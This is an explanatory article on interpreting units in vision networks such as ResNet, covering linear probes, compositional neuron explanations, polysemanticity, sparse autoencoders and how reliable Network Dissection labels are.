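Net2Vec is a version of a common method called linear probing. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of a layer's activations with a threshold. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the network. The probe's weights form a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space.

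Another well-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), classifies whole images instead of individual positions. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) treats Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV as a single family because all three represent a concept by a classifier on the network's activations. In Network Dissection, the classifier uses only one unit.

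Probes also outperform single units in a ResNet. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) tests supervised concept probes in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The probes had a mean IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the layer's units. Precision, the share of marked patches that show the concept, was 0.84 for the probes and 0.69 for the units. Recall, the share of the concept's patches that a detector marks, differed more, at 0.60 for the probes and 0.20 for the units.

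This comparison suggests that much of what single units miss is still present in the layer. It isn't a replication of Net2Vec, because the probes and the units don't cover exactly the same concepts and the probes learned their own thresholds. A direct replication on layer4 would have to deal with its coarse 7×7 maps. In Net2Vec, GoogLeNet did worse than VGG-16 with maps of this size, but better when Fong and Vedaldi used an earlier layer with 14×14 maps.

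### Does the network use what a probe finds?

The standard objection to probes is that they can find information the network never uses. A probe trained to detect dogs may pick up any trace of dogs in the activations, including one that has no effect on the output.

Suppose a dog raises unit A by 1, while bright light raises both A and B by 1. A probe can compute A − B, which is 1 when a dog is present and 0 otherwise, whatever the lighting. If all later layers read only B, the dog doesn't affect the network's answer, even though the probe detects it perfectly.

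The example also shows that detecting a concept and changing it can involve different directions. The probe detects dogs along (1, −1), which the 2025 ResNet study calls the decoding direction, but adding a dog to the image moves the activations along (1, 0), which it calls the encoding direction. The decoding direction shows where a concept is present. Testing whether the concept affects the output requires shifting the activations along the encoding direction and checking whether the output changes.

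One reply to the objection is that a linear probe only computes a weighted sum, as every filter in the next layer does, so the network could use the same information. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes to more powerful ones, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

A stronger reply is to test the effect directly, as in RCAV, a method Pfau and colleagues introduced in 2020. Researchers shift a layer's activations along a concept's direction, record whether the probability of each class rises or falls, and compare the effect with that of random directions. In this test, 304 of 448 learned directions in the ResNet-18 had a significant effect on at least one class. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise actions in videos, the result depended heavily on how the directions were learned. Of 1,792 directions, 1,353 were significant when learned with one version of the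 method and 393 when learned with another.

RCAV doesn't measure the size of the change, so a direction can pass the test while having only a tiny effect. Directions with a strong influence aren't necessarily easy to interpret. In the ResNet-18, the directions that matched concepts worst had the most consistent influence on the output. The researchers suggest that these directions mix several concepts and therefore affect many classes, while a direction that represents one concept affects only a few.

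### Directions learned without labels

Probes can only find concepts for which someone has labelled examples. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) avoids the need for labels by relying on the fact that a small image patch usually shows only a few concepts. A patch of a car, for example, is not also a patch of a plane or the sky.

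The method rotates the layer's axes until only a few of the new directions respond at each position. It also encourages at least one confident response per position and penalises directions that hardly ever respond. Network Dissection is then used to name the directions. Without the penalty, the directions in a ResNet-18 had a much lower total IoU than the units. With it, they had a higher total IoU than the units and matched a wider variety of concepts.

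As in the example with two units, better directions may not be the only reason, because Doumanoglou and colleagues used a learned threshold for each learned direction but kept the fixed 0.5% threshold for the units.

The 2025 study dropped the requirement that directions be at right angles to each other. It compared 512 learned directions with the 512 units of the same ResNet-18 layer, and with 512 directions from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that picks the directions along which activations vary most.

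| | Units | Learned directions | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors (IoU above 0.04) | 414 | 407 | 180 |
| Different concepts | 204 | 269 | 63 |
| Different objects | 43 | 66 | 13 |
| Different scenes | 135 | 165 | 15 |
| Mean IoU | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Mean precision | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Patches marked by at least one direction | 49% | 86% | 77% |

Learning directions matched 32% more concepts with about the same number of detectors, because fewer detectors were duplicates. PCA's poor result agrees with the rotation tests, where directions chosen without regard to concepts also did worse than units.

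Average precision compares the directions more fairly because it ranks all patches by how strongly they activate a detector and needs no threshold. In the ResNet-18, it was 0.43 for the units, 0.47 for the learned directions, and 0.51 for a second version of the method. The learned directions still did better than the units, but by less than the mean IoU suggests. Their advantage was larger in the ResNet-50 trained on videos, where average precision was 0.26 for the units and 0.43 for both versions.

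### One concept, several directions

The learned directions in the ResNet-18 were precise, but their recall was only 0.20, no better than that of the units. When the researchers combined all detectors with the same label and marked a patch if any of them did, recall rose to 0.35 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Detectors with the same label therefore seem to respond to different examples of the concept.

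Mikriukov and colleagues found a similar pattern by learning a separate concept vector for each image and then grouping the vectors. In several networks, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. A single vector trained on as few as 50 to 100 images averaged out the smaller groups. The researchers also found overlaps between concepts, such as cars, buses and trucks in the object-detection network DETR.

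This makes it harder to say how many units a concept needs. Several units can carry a concept because each responds to different examples of it, such as near and distant cars. Each unit may then have a clear meaning that is narrower than the label. In other cases, as with the two units in the first example, only the units' joint activity identifies the concept.

### Interpreting a low score

If Network Dissection finds no detector for a concept in a layer, the concept may be absent from the layer or spread over several units. A probe can often distinguish between the two. If it recognises the concept in new images, the layer contains the information. If it fails, the concept may be absent, but the probe may also have had too few training examples, or the concept may not be detectable from a weighted sum of the units' activations.

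Probes don't help if the layer's concepts are missing from the list of labels, since there are no labels to train the probes on. Directions learned without labels may still pick up such a concept, but someone then has to look at the images that activate each direction most and work out what those images have in common.

A low score can be hard to interpret, as the results for colours in the ResNet-18 show. None of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched a colour, and only one learned direction did. The network may have discarded most colour information by that point. But the low score could also reflect the 0.04 cut-off, which is especially strict for common colours, or colour information being spread across many units, since marking colours in AlexNet worked best with 128 units. Training a probe for each colour on the ResNet-18 layer would be a better test of whether the information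 remains than counting the layer's detectors.

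## Units that respond to several concepts

A single unit can also respond to several concepts, but Network Dissection doesn't show this because it reports only the unit's best label. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, half of them on dogs and half on cars, and each concept covers 20,000 pixels. The unit's IoU is 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.20 for each concept. The label "dog" fits only half of the active pixels, while "dog or car" fits all of them and has an IoU of 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25.

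Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A unit can match more than one label without being polysemantic. For example, a unit that matches both "armchair" and "sofa" may respond to padded seats in general.

### Formulas instead of labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe each unit with a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula marks a set of pixels, just as a single concept does, so the IoU works in the same way. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search, which extends only the most promising ones:

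1. Score every concept on its own, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and extend them again, up to a maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes each unit with a logical formula that can combine several concepts using AND, OR and NOT. The paper applies this method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between the image regions where a unit is active and those that match its formula, rose from 0.059 with a single concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten. Longer formulas added little.

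Formulas describe unit 106 better than any single label does. Its best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts reached 0.12 and one with ten reached 0.17. The longest formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to respond to most kinds of sports field.

Mu and Andreas then inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units.

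| What the unit responds to | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | kinds of tower |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape, which all have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | – |

The researchers count the first 88 units (69%) as meaningful and the other 40 (31%) as polysemantic. The boundary depends on whether someone notices what a unit's concepts have in common. Broden has no label for vertical rails, and if nobody had noticed the shared appearance in the second group, 53% of the units would have counted as polysemantic.

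### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can discard a concept that would have been useful later. If neither "white" nor "table" is among the best concepts in the first step, the search never tries "white AND table", even if the unit responds mainly to white tables.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, introduced a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a chosen length. It calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that extensions of each partial formula could reach, and discards any partial formula whose upper limit is below the best lower limit found so far. With Broden's 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. The search took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than ordinary beam search.

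The table shows how often beam search missed the best formula, and the mean IoUs for the units where the two methods disagreed.

| Network | Beam search not optimal | IoU with beam search | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* add a fourth network, EfficientViT, at 26%. Beam search therefore seems good enough for most ResNet-18 units, and the formulas it misses are only slightly better than those it finds. The guarantee covers only formulas made from the available concepts and connectors. For example, AND, OR and NOT can't express that a chair is close to a table, although La Rosa and Gilpin list later methods that include relative position.

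In 17% of the ResNet-18 cases where the methods disagreed, the two formulas had the same IoU but different meanings. One beam-search formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not exclude them. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so both formulas mark the same pixels, and scores based on these images cannot be used to determine which one is right.

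### When a longer formula only fits

A longer formula can score higher without describing the unit much better. Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels and its best concept also covers 5,000 pixels, with an overlap of 560. The IoU is 560 / 9,440 = 0.059. Sinks cover 1,000 other pixels, and the unit is active on 80 of them. Adding "OR sink" to the formula raises the IoU to 640 / 10,360 = 0.062, even though the unit is inactive on 92% of the sink pixels.

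An OR clause raises the score if the ratio of active to inactive pixels it adds is higher than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, only 5.6% of the added pixels need to be active. That is about 11 times the 0.5% expected by chance, so the clause may reflect a real preference, but saying that the unit detects sinks would be misleading.

Chance also inflates scores more than it does with single labels, because beam search for formulas of up to three concepts can score more than 50,000 candidates per unit. Choosing formulas on one set of images and scoring them on another would show how much of the improvement is real.

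La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also warn that longer formulas can inflate the IoU. In their ResNet-18 results, using three concepts instead of one raised the mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08. But the label covered only slightly more of the unit's active pixels (15%, up from 14%), and the unit was active on only slightly more of the label's pixels (18%, up from 15%). Both percentages also varied less between units when the formulas had three concepts. This suggests that longer formulas raise the IoU partly by avoiding labels that are much too large or too small for the active region.

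Longer formulas also make units look more distinct. Of the single-concept labels Mu and Andreas found, 42% belonged to only one unit, while "pool table" belonged to 15. When formulas could combine three concepts, 97% were unique. Mu and Andreas interpret this as specialisation, but with billions of possible formulas, even very similar units are unlikely to get exactly the same one.

A stronger test is whether a formula predicts something new about the network. Each unit in the last layer of a ResNet has a weight for every output class, so Mu and Andreas looked for units that strongly supported a class but whose formulas included something odd. Then they edited images to match:

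- One unit supporting "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room".
- One unit supporting "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. Making the water blue changed the answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

The second edit also caused errors in several other networks trained on Places365, which suggests that they had learned the same bias from the data. The igloo didn't work on all of them, and some edits depended on the size and position of the pasted object. These are selected examples, so they show that formulas can reveal errors but not how often they do. Pasting in an igloo changes many units, so the new answer doesn't prove that this unit caused the change.

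### Weaker activations

The formulas so far describe only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula in each. The table shows their results for the last layer of ResNet-18. A range counts as unspecialised if its formula is generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Active pixels covered by the formula | Unspecialised |
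|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The weakest activations have the highest IoU but the least informative formulas. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks, every range received similarly generic labels. The search seems to return such labels when activations have no clear pattern, and they score well because common colours cover large areas. A high IoU alone therefore doesn't show that a unit has learned anything, and comparing IoUs between ranges is misleading.

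Above the weakest range, formulas often became more specific as activations rose. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Moderate activations also tended to surround the object that caused the strongest ones. Enlarging the 7×7 activation maps may partly explain this, since interpolation surrounds every peak with intermediate values.

Other units responded to different things at different activation strengths. The formulas for unit 368 included windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues stress that their judgement is subjective. They also used a stricter standard, counting a unit as monosemantic only if all five of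 its formulas were related, which explains part of the difference.

### Why concepts share a unit

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction. Let a and b be the activations of the two units, and suppose a dog produces (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a lamp (1, 1). The next layer can recover the features with three filters, each followed by a ReLU:

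- dog = ReLU(a − b)
- car = ReLU(b − a)
- lamp = ReLU(a + b − 1)

| In the image | a | b | Dog output | Car output | Lamp output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first unit responds to dogs and lamps, so it is polysemantic. The network can still distinguish dogs, cars and lamps when they appear separately, but a dog and a car together look like a lamp. If each object appears independently at 1% of positions, this produces about one false lamp for every hundred real ones, compared with one for every four if each appears at half of all positions. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present.

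It's unclear how much of the polysemanticity in ResNets comes from superposition. The learned directions in the ResNet-18 layer discussed earlier matched 269 concepts, fewer than the layer's 512 units, so this count doesn't show that the layer represents more concepts than it has units. Superposition is still possible, because the layer may represent many things that aren't in Broden.

Concepts can also end up in the same unit by accident. A feature may develop in whichever unit has suitable starting weights. If 30 features each settled on one of 512 units at random, the chance that at least two would share a unit is about 58%, even though most units would remain free. If the sharing is accidental, retraining the network from different starting weights should produce different pairs of concepts.

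Skip connections offer another possible route, as in the mixed channels that Longon found in ResNet-18.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, different units in the previous layer probably activate it in each case. PURE, a method from 2024, uses this difference to sort a unit's strongest activations into groups. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, go further and divide the unit itself into several subunits. DUNE works in four steps:

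1. Find the image positions that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each position, multiply every incoming activation by its weight to get its contribution to the unit.
3. Group positions with similar patterns of contributions.
4. Create a subunit for each group, and assign each incoming weight to the groups for which it matters most. If there is no clear winner, split the weight equally among all the subunits.

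For example, suppose a unit receives input from a dog-face unit (weight 2), a wheel unit (weight 3) and an edge unit (weight 1). The dog subunit gets weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the car subunit gets 0, 3 and 0.5. If a dog image activates the face and edge units at 1, the subunits have values of 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original unit's value of 3. DUNE can therefore split units without changing the network's output.

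PURE also leaves the network unchanged, but it doesn't create subunits that researchers can adjust separately. Its clustering method requires the number of groups in advance, while DUNE determines this number from the data.

Both methods depend on the previous layer to separate the concepts. If the same incoming units respond to both dogs and cars, the contributions may not form distinct groups. DUNE can also create several subunits for the same concept, because it treats each original unit separately.

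DUNE currently handles only fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. The last convolution of a ResNet bottleneck block is 1×1, so the method could in principle split the block's contribution to a channel. It couldn't split the skip connection's contribution in the same way, because that doesn't pass through the convolution's weights.

### Splitting a unit by its outputs

A unit can also have different effects depending on which part of the network uses its activation. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studies this in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP represents both as vectors in the same space, so researchers can compare part of an image's representation directly with words.

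CLIP's version of ResNet replaces the final averaging step with several attention heads. Each head computes its own weighted average over the image positions and converts the result into part of the output vector. The output is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each pair of unit and head.

Some pairs represent narrower concepts than the unit as a whole. Unit 624 responds to butterflies in general, for example, but its contribution through head 21 is strongest for clothing with butterflies on it.

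Bu and Gandelsman also found that a single direction describes each pair's contribution well. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7% when they replaced all contributions with these approximations, but fell to 66.9% when they used one direction per unit. This difference largely follows from how the contributions are calculated, because a pair always contributes a single number multiplied by a fixed vector, while a unit contributes through a different vector for each head. Bu and Gandelsman report that pairs remain polysemantic, and the accuracy result isn't evidence that pairs are easier to interpret.

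The most important pairs account for most of the output. Replacing all but the top 20% with their average contributions reduced accuracy by only about 5%. The method doesn't apply directly to an ordinary ResNet, which has no attention heads.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns features from a whole layer rather than splitting one unit at a time. It rewrites the layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The idea builds on decades of research into sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

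Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write the standard version as two equations. For a vector of activations φ, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ = ReLU(W(φ − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

and the reconstructed activations are

φ̂ = b_d + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

W contains the weights that detect the features, b_d and b_e are constants, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training makes φ̂ as close as possible to φ while keeping the number or total strength of active features low.

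In the earlier example with two units, an autoencoder could learn three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (1, 1) could then mean either a lamp alone or a dog and a car together. Sparse training favours the lamp because it needs only one active feature. This interpretation is usually correct if the three objects rarely appear together.

Bağcı and colleagues compared several autoencoders with the raw units of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. DINOv2 is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. Most of the methods in the comparison produced eight times as many features as the layer had units. The table shows four measures:

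- **Image similarity:** how alike the network's representations are for the 100 images that activate a feature most (100 means identical).
- **Prediction:** the correlation between a feature's activations and those predicted from a single named concept, in percent.
- **Wins:** how often three vision-language models chose a method's features as more coherent in pairwise comparisons.
- **Accuracy:** the network's classification accuracy when the method's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

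| Features | Image similarity | Prediction | Wins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 84.3% |
| Standard autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27% | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47% | 82.2% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 67% | 84.3% |

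Autoencoder features aren't always easier to interpret than raw units. The standard and JumpReLU autoencoders had lower image similarity than the raw units and won fewer comparisons, while the other three autoencoders did better than the raw units on both measures. The ranking changed in a different transformer, where the standard autoencoder won 49% of comparisons and the raw units won 40%, although JumpReLU again came last.

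The measures don't always agree either. Semi-NMF, an older method that represents activations as a weighted sum with no negative weights, won 78% of the DINOv2 comparisons, more than DUNE did. But it scored lower on image similarity and prediction, and replacing the activations with its reconstruction reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

The evidence for DUNE's advantage comes from its own developers' tests. They trained the autoencoders on only two positions per image to save memory, and more data might have improved the results. It's also unclear how well the ranking applies to ResNets. The ReLU after each block gives a ResNet's units an advantage over random directions, which might leave autoencoders less room for improvement.

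Averages can also hide problems in the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were harder to interpret and more often redundant. The autoencoders had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, but the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each input in the median autoencoder and more than 30% in some.

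Suppose 990 of 1,000 features are monosemantic but the other ten produce 30% of the activation. The autoencoder would be 99% monosemantic by a simple average, but only 70% if features were weighted by activation. It isn't known whether autoencoders trained on image networks have the same problem. The DINOv2 comparison wouldn't reveal it, because its image-similarity and prediction scores weight every feature equally.

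## Whether a unit's label describes what the unit does

Calling a unit a "bus detector" suggests that it responds to most buses and to little else. Network Dissection gives each unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, which doesn't test this directly. The label may be the best match among the candidate concepts and still describe the unit badly. Checking the label requires measuring how many buses the unit misses, finding what else activates it, and testing whether other images or another score would produce a different label.

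### Misses and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of how selective a unit is. They used 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly and examined about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. Four of the measures were:

- **Precision:** the share of the 60 images activating the unit most that belong to a single class. Above 75%, the unit would have counted as an object detector in the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues.
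- **Class selectivity:** (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and b is its mean activation for all other images.
- **Recall at perfect precision:** the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does.
- **Informedness:** the share of the class's images above a threshold, minus the share of all other images above it. Each unit gets the class and threshold that give the highest value.

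The measures disagreed widely. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in the whole network was 8%, for a unit that preferred monarch butterflies. That unit had a precision of 97%, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

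A unit can have high class selectivity without reliably detecting its preferred class. A unit that responds to one butterfly photograph and nothing else has a class selectivity of 1, the maximum, even though it misses every other butterfly. One real unit scored 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from its preferred class.

A unit can separate two groups well, as measured by informedness, and still produce mostly false alarms. The best unit, which also preferred butterflies, had an informedness of 0.91, or a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 85.6% for the airplane unit in VGG-16. But only 1,241 of the photographs show monarch butterflies, so other images outnumber them by about 580 to 1. If 9% of the other images pass the threshold, there are nearly 65,000 false alarms. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above this unit's threshold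 were not butterflies. Their other figures allow at most about 98%, but they still support the conclusion that most of these images were false alarms.

A stricter threshold replaces the false alarms with misses. Of the 60 images that activated another butterfly unit most strongly, 59 showed butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of all the butterflies, and 72 butterflies didn't activate the unit at all.

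### Units with the label "bus"

Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from three bus classes. The table shows five of the units.

| Network and training data | Unit | IoU with "bus" | Buses in top 100 images | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
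| VGG-16, Places365 | 191 | 0.15 | 45 | 131.9 | 16.1 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 27 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 0 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 582 | 0.08 | 58 | 125.7 | 22.0 |

All five units respond more to buses on average, but a unit's IoU poorly predicts how many of its top images contain buses. Unit 494 has a higher IoU than unit 582 but no buses in its top 100 images.

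Some of the false alarms may not be real errors. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a unit's correct response to a bus in the background counts as a false alarm if the label names something else. Correcting for this could lower the false-alarm figures somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain why a bus unit has no buses among its top 100 images.

### What should count as a detector?

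Gale and colleagues accept that whether a unit counts as an object detector is partly a question of terminology. The strictest standard requires a unit to respond more to every image of its class than to any other image, and they found no unit that did. They also suggest a more lenient standard, which requires a unit to have some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They conclude that the hidden layers they tested contain no object detectors.

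The lenient standard, which requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, is still far stricter than an IoU of 0.04. The IoU is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, so a unit that meets the standard must have an IoU above 1/3. Applied to pixels, the standard would exclude all ten ResNet units on the project page of Bau and colleagues, the best of which, the train unit, has an IoU of 0.293. It would also exclude every unit whose concept covers more than three times the unit's active region, because the fixed threshold then caps the IoU below 1/3.

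Bau and colleagues can reply that their cut-off of 0.04 requires only partial alignment with a concept, which the bus units show. Only 0.3% of the test images are of buses, so a unit with 45 bus images in its top 100 has 150 times as many as expected by chance.

This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't justify treating the labels as reliable. When unit 191 is highly active, there is still about an even chance that the image doesn't show a bus. None of these tests used a ResNet, so we don't know whether its best units would do better.

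### Different images, different labels

A label also depends on the probe images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both part of Broden. 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off with both sets.

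| Unit | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU, ADE20K | IoU, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 386 | bus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

About half of the 123 units received very different labels, like the last three in the table. The paper's main text gives the number as 60 and its appendix as 69.

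Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. If a unit responds to something that horses and pool tables share, such as four legs under a broad top, its label will depend on whether the images contain horses or pool tables.

Some units may instead be polysemantic and respond to both concepts separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because only seven of the 69 units exceeded 0.04 for both labels. But this test can easily miss a polysemantic unit. Suppose a unit responds to every horse and every pool table, and horses cover 100 of every million pixels in ADE20K. If the unit is active on 5,000 of every million pixels, its IoU with "horse" can't exceed 100 / 5,000 = 0.02, which is below the 0.04 threshold.

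Learned directions have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained concept vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors recognised their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.1. Using many units instead of one therefore doesn't make an explanation independent of the images used to produce it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, in this case Places365. To compare ADE20K and Pascal, they retrained the final layer on each collection to reproduce the network's original scene predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20K is closer to Places365. The ADE20K labels are therefore probably a better guide to what the units do on Places365 images. The Pascal labels differ,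 but they may be just as accurate for Pascal images.

### Missing words

A labeling method can't label a unit correctly if its list of concepts lacks the right word, whichever everyday images it uses. In the mammogram study by Wu and colleagues, experts' descriptions of units often matched BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary that radiologists use for breast images. For example, the experts described one layer4 unit in ResNet-152 as "calcification adjacent to masses". The networks had been trained only to tell whether an image patch showed cancer, without being given any of these terms.

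Broden lacks such terms, but expert descriptions are also limited because the experts saw only the patches that activated a unit most. Their descriptions may be precise about those patches without showing how many other calcifications the unit misses.

### Noise in the probe images

A unit's label can change even when the images look the same to a person. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to Broden and repeated Network Dissection on a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.05, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

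| Layer | Labels changed, noise 0.02 | Labels changed, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| conv3_3 | 0% | 0.8% |
| conv4_3 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| conv5_3 | 5.9% | 17.8% |

The effect grows with depth, so the object labels in late layers are the least stable. The type of noise matters too. Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 12.5% of the labels in conv5_3 at a strength of 0.02 and 41.6% at 0.05.

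These figures count any change of label, so they include units whose two best concepts had nearly the same score. Such units could switch labels without responding very differently. Reporting the second-best concept too would help identify them. Random noise is also a mild test. Srivastava and colleagues changed most labels in the late layers of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with small, deliberate alterations to less than 10% of the images.

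### Does the score fall when the label is wrong?

The choice of score also matters, because some scores hardly change when the label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores by writing each as a function of two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether the concept is present in that input. For IoU, an input can be a single pixel.

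Two tests then check whether a score falls when someone spoils the concept labels:

1. **Missing labels:** Remove half of the concept's labels at random. The concept is now too narrow, as if someone had labelled a dog unit "black dog".
2. **Extra labels:** Add labels to random inputs until there are twice as many. The concept is now too broad, like "animal" for a dog unit.

Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 dog images in a set of 100,000. With the correct labels, all four scores in the table equal 1. The middle columns show what happens to the scores in this example, and the last two show how often each one fell in real networks.

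| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Real units whose score fell, labels removed | Real units whose score fell, labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Precision here is the share of images activating the unit that show the concept, and recall is the share of images showing the concept that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.

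A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, with both real and simulated units. Only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. Accuracy barely changes in the example because 99,900 of the images contain no dog and don't activate the unit, so the score is close to 1 regardless of the other 100.

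The result for precision is a problem for the common practice of judging a unit by the images that activate it most. If all of these images show dogs, they also all show animals, so the labels "dog" and "animal" have equal precision, and precision doesn't help us choose the better one. Researchers still use this method because it only requires people to look at those images.

IoU does well in this comparison, but passing the tests doesn't show that the labels are accurate. The tests measure whether a score falls when the labels get worse, and even a very low score can fall. They don't justify an IoU of 0.04 as a cut-off.

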